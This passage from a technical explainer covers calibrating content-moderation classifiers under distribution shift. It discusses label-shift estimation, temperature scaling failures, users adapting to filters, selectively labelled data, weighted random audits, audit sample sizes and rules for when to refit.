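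### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

An operator can sometimes estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled items. The method of Saerens and colleagues (2002) starts with the old prevalence, adjusts every score, takes the average adjusted score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this method competes well with newer ones if the engineer calibrates the scores first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) likewise notes that overconfident scores need calibration before such an estimate.

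The method can do harm when more than the prevalence has changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested it on language models that judge whether an answer is correct. In simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, it improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. When they moved real models from one kind of task to another, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 49% of cases. On average, it worsened the score by 0.023, although the 95% interval included zero.

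Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can repair calibration from unlabelled items without some assumption about what has changed. If all the new items look identical to the classifier, the unlabelled data would be the same whether 25% or 75% of them were positive. Any single score would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of those cases.

### Changes in content

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on data that differed from the training data. They fitted a temperature on undistorted images, then applied it to images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. ECE stayed low for slight distortions but rose significantly for stronger ones. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on the distorted images, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained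 networks was better still.

Ovadia and colleagues simulated a change in the data for a two-class task, using ad-click data, by replacing some of the input features with random values. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no correction. This could happen if the fitted temperature was below 1, because scaling would make the scores more extreme just as they became less reliable.

Minderer and colleagues found that as images became more distorted, calibration worsened more slowly in two newer network families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, than in other families. This held both with and without a temperature fitted on clean images.

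Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes, such as new hospital scanners and differences in tissue staining, on eight tasks. For single networks, calibration on the changed data was best when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of the original calibration images. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for changed data, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images.

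The extra images did not help when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged several networks. They got the best overall results by fine-tuning large pretrained models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and averaging their predictions.

Temperature scaling can fail completely when the data change severely after deployment. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear images. The unscaled networks were already well calibrated on clear images, so the fitted temperatures had little to correct and could not account for the errors that appeared under cloud. A different type of classifier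 roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clear images.

The networks' calibration on clear images also barely predicted which would be best calibrated under that cloud level. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues found that the image models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did best on several other image collections. The severity of the change may explain part of the difference, since the rankings in the satellite study changed less under mild corruption.

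The language-model judges of Afrin and Shihab provide evidence closer to text triage. The judges scored answers in eight areas, including mathematics, code and summarization. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, for 448 combinations of judge and areas:

| Correction | Average ECE | Cases in which the Brier score got worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
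| Temperature from another area | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from another area | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new area | 0.254 | 9% |

A temperature fitted in one area helped in others because most of these judges were overconfident in every area. Platt scaling carried over less well, probably because its intercept also depends on how often answers are correct, which varied between areas. Each ECE comes from only 24 test items in four bins. Even a calibrated judge with scores near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.13 on so few items, so the remaining error is smaller than the table suggests.

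Sixteen labels would be far too few for the triage example. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 16 items has an 85% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Conformal guarantees have the same weakness, and so do thresholds chosen without probabilities. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions. On benign prompts from real users, one detector flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. With 9,900 benign items, that would mean about 1,150 to 2,700 false alarms instead of 495.

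### People who adapt to the classifier

Past frequencies can also stop predicting future ones because people change their behavior in response to the classifier. Suppose the system allows 9,000 posts with an average harm probability of 0.004, so about 36 are harmful. Users whose posts were blocked then reword 50 of them until they score equally low. The allowed group now contains 86 harmful posts out of 9,050, more than twice the predicted rate. The prevalence correction doesn't apply, because the wording of harmful posts has changed while their prevalence has not. No temperature or intercept can separate the reworded posts from benign ones with the same score.

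In performative prediction, a prediction influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers retrain a model on new data, deploying it changes the data again, and the model soon needs more retraining.

Outcomes can also move away from a prediction because people act on it, which *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls self-negating. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, and treatment halves the risk. Patients with a correct score of 0.30 then have the bad outcome only 15% of the time. The hospital needs to know the risk without treatment to decide whom to treat, but its records show the risk with treatment. Refitting the scores to these records would lower 0.30 to 0.15. The hospital would then stop treating these patients, and their risk would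 return to 30%.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes one theoretical goal, a stable point at which predictions match the outcomes they produce. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust a model in repeated steps and prove that its risk stays within a chosen limit throughout. But such theories usually assume that behaviour changes gradually as the classifier changes, and a successful way around a filter can spread suddenly. A stable point can also be a bad one. In the hospital example, calibration to the outcomes after treatment would not tell doctors whom to treat.

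### Labels that exist only for some items

Refitting requires labels, but reviewers label only the items they see, so allowed and blocked items usually remain unlabelled. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank that learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

If the score alone determines which items go to review, the review outcomes correctly show the harm rate at each score between 0.05 and 0.90. They provide no evidence about scores outside that range. Suppose a new type of post scores about 0.01 but is harmful 5% of the time. None of these posts goes to review, so they would not affect a temperature refitted on review outcomes, however many harmful ones the system allows.

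The bias is worse if labels also come from user reports. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that users report 5% of harmful posts and 0.5% of benign ones. Of 10,000 posts correctly scored at 0.03, users would report about 15 of the 300 harmful posts and 48 of the 9,700 benign ones. About 24% of the reported posts would be harmful, so refitting on these labels would wrongly raise the scores.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated this problem with a perfectly calibrated model. The model appeared to underestimate risk when patients with the disease were more likely to have a recorded label, and to overestimate it when patients without the disease were more likely to have one. Giving more weight to the kinds of patients that were missing recovered the correct calibration curve in both cases.

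Weighting does not always work. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that, among items with the same recorded features, the chance of being labeled doesn't depend on the true outcome, and that every kind of item has some chance of being labeled. The first condition fails if a reviewer or judge acts on information that the system didn't record, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes ordinary adjustment as infeasible in that case. The second fails in triage because an item scored 0.01 never goes to review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the system has recorded everything relevant.

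### Random audits

A random audit meets both conditions by design. The system sends a random share of allowed and blocked items to reviewers and records each item's chance of selection. A content moderator can judge a blocked post without publishing it, but a bank would have to make some loans it would normally refuse.

Each label then receives a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the system handles 10,000 items:

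| Action | Items | Chance of getting a label | Labelled items | Harmful items found | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 9,400 | 1 in 10 | 940 | 2 | 20 |
| Review | 540 | 1 | 540 | 35 | 35 |
| Block | 60 | 1 in 2 | 30 | 27 | 54 |

The weighted estimate is 109 harmful items, or 1.1% of the traffic. The unweighted prevalence among the labelled items is 4.2%. When refitting a temperature or intercept, the engineer should multiply each item's contribution to the negative log-likelihood by the same weight. Large weights make the result noisy. The estimate of 20 missed items is based on only two discovered items, and its 95% interval is about 2 to 72.

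### How many items to audit

If a fraction r of allowed items is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − r)^n. At r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. An operator who audits about 3,000 allowed items and finds no harm can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, finding nothing in n audits supports an upper limit of about 3/n. A single discovery raises the number of audits needed by more than half:

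| Harm rate to rule out | Audits needed if none is harmful | Audits needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | About 95 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |

At 100 audits a day, collecting 3,000 takes a month, and the result is an average over that month. A change in the last few days could easily go unnoticed.

The limit also applies only to allowed items as a whole. Suppose 1% of them are in a rare language, and 5% of those are harmful. An audit of 3,000 items would include about 30 in that language and have a 21% chance of finding no harmful items among them. The operator can sample more heavily from rare languages and from items with scores just below 0.05, as long as it weights the audited items to account for this.

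Reviewer mistakes matter more in audits than in ordinary review because nearly every audited item is benign. Reviewers who label 5% of benign items as harmful would report about 150 harmful items in an audit of 3,000, even if there were none. A second reviewer should therefore check every item labeled harmful. Reviewers also miss some harmful items, and if they miss 10%, the upper limit on the rate of harmful items rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000.

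### What to log and when to refit

For each item, the system should log the raw logit, the corrected score, the action, the reason for any review, its chance of being selected for an audit and each reviewer's answer. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt, policy, correction and thresholds. With the raw logits, an engineer can test a new correction on old items without running the model again.

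Without labels, the operator can still track the share of items allowed, reviewed and blocked each day, and the distribution of logits in each language. A sudden change in either is a reason to audit more items. The scores may no longer be correct even if both stay stable, because the harm rate at each score could have changed.

With audit labels, the operator can compare the number of harmful items in each score range with the sum of the scores. If 400 audited items have scores near 0.04, about 16 should be harmful, and chance alone would usually give between 8 and 24. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the scores are too low. The pattern of errors helps to identify the right response:

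| Pattern in the labelled items | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of harm are wrong by a similar factor at every score, and the ranking is as good as before | Prevalence | Change the intercept and keep the temperature |
| Low scores are too low and high scores are too high | Overconfidence | Refit the temperature and intercept |
| The ranking has become worse | New content or adaptation | Retrain the classifier |
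| Scores are wrong in one language or source | A change in that group | Fit a separate correction if the group has enough labels |

Refitting on a fixed schedule can replace a good temperature with a noisy one, especially if there are few new errors. A safer rule is to fit the new correction on some of the audited items, compare it with the old one on the rest using weighted negative log-likelihood, and adopt it only if it is clearly better.

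A new model version needs a new temperature, even if its accuracy is the same, because its logits may have a different scale. A guard model also needs a new temperature when its prompt or set of answer labels changes. The operator should then check the reliability diagram near both thresholds, the error rates for each group and the expected number of reviews before the new version makes automatic decisions.

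A policy change that redefines harm makes some old labels wrong, so reviewers must relabel a sample before anyone refits the scores. If only the losses change, the operator keeps the temperature and recalculates the thresholds.

### When to widen the review band

New labels take time to collect. Until they arrive, the operator can limit losses by sending items with a wider range of scores to review, and can calculate that range from the size of the suspected error. If the true odds of harm might be up to twice the stated odds, the lower threshold moves from a score of 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) to 0.026 (odds of 1 to 38). If the true odds might also be as low as half the stated odds, the upper threshold moves from 0.90 to 0.947. The wider range requires enough reviewers, and the operator should return to the normal thresholds once a new correction has passed its checks.

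Widening the review range doesn't help if the classifier is confidently wrong. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when they set aside the 10% of images on which each network was least confident. As image corruption became more severe, the gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident networks, setting those images aside lowered accuracy. A new kind of harmful post that scores 0.001 would also fall outside any range that reviewers could handle. If the operator can identify the affected items by language, source, file type or another attribute, the system should send all of them to review regardless of score. If not, random audits are the most reliable way to find them.
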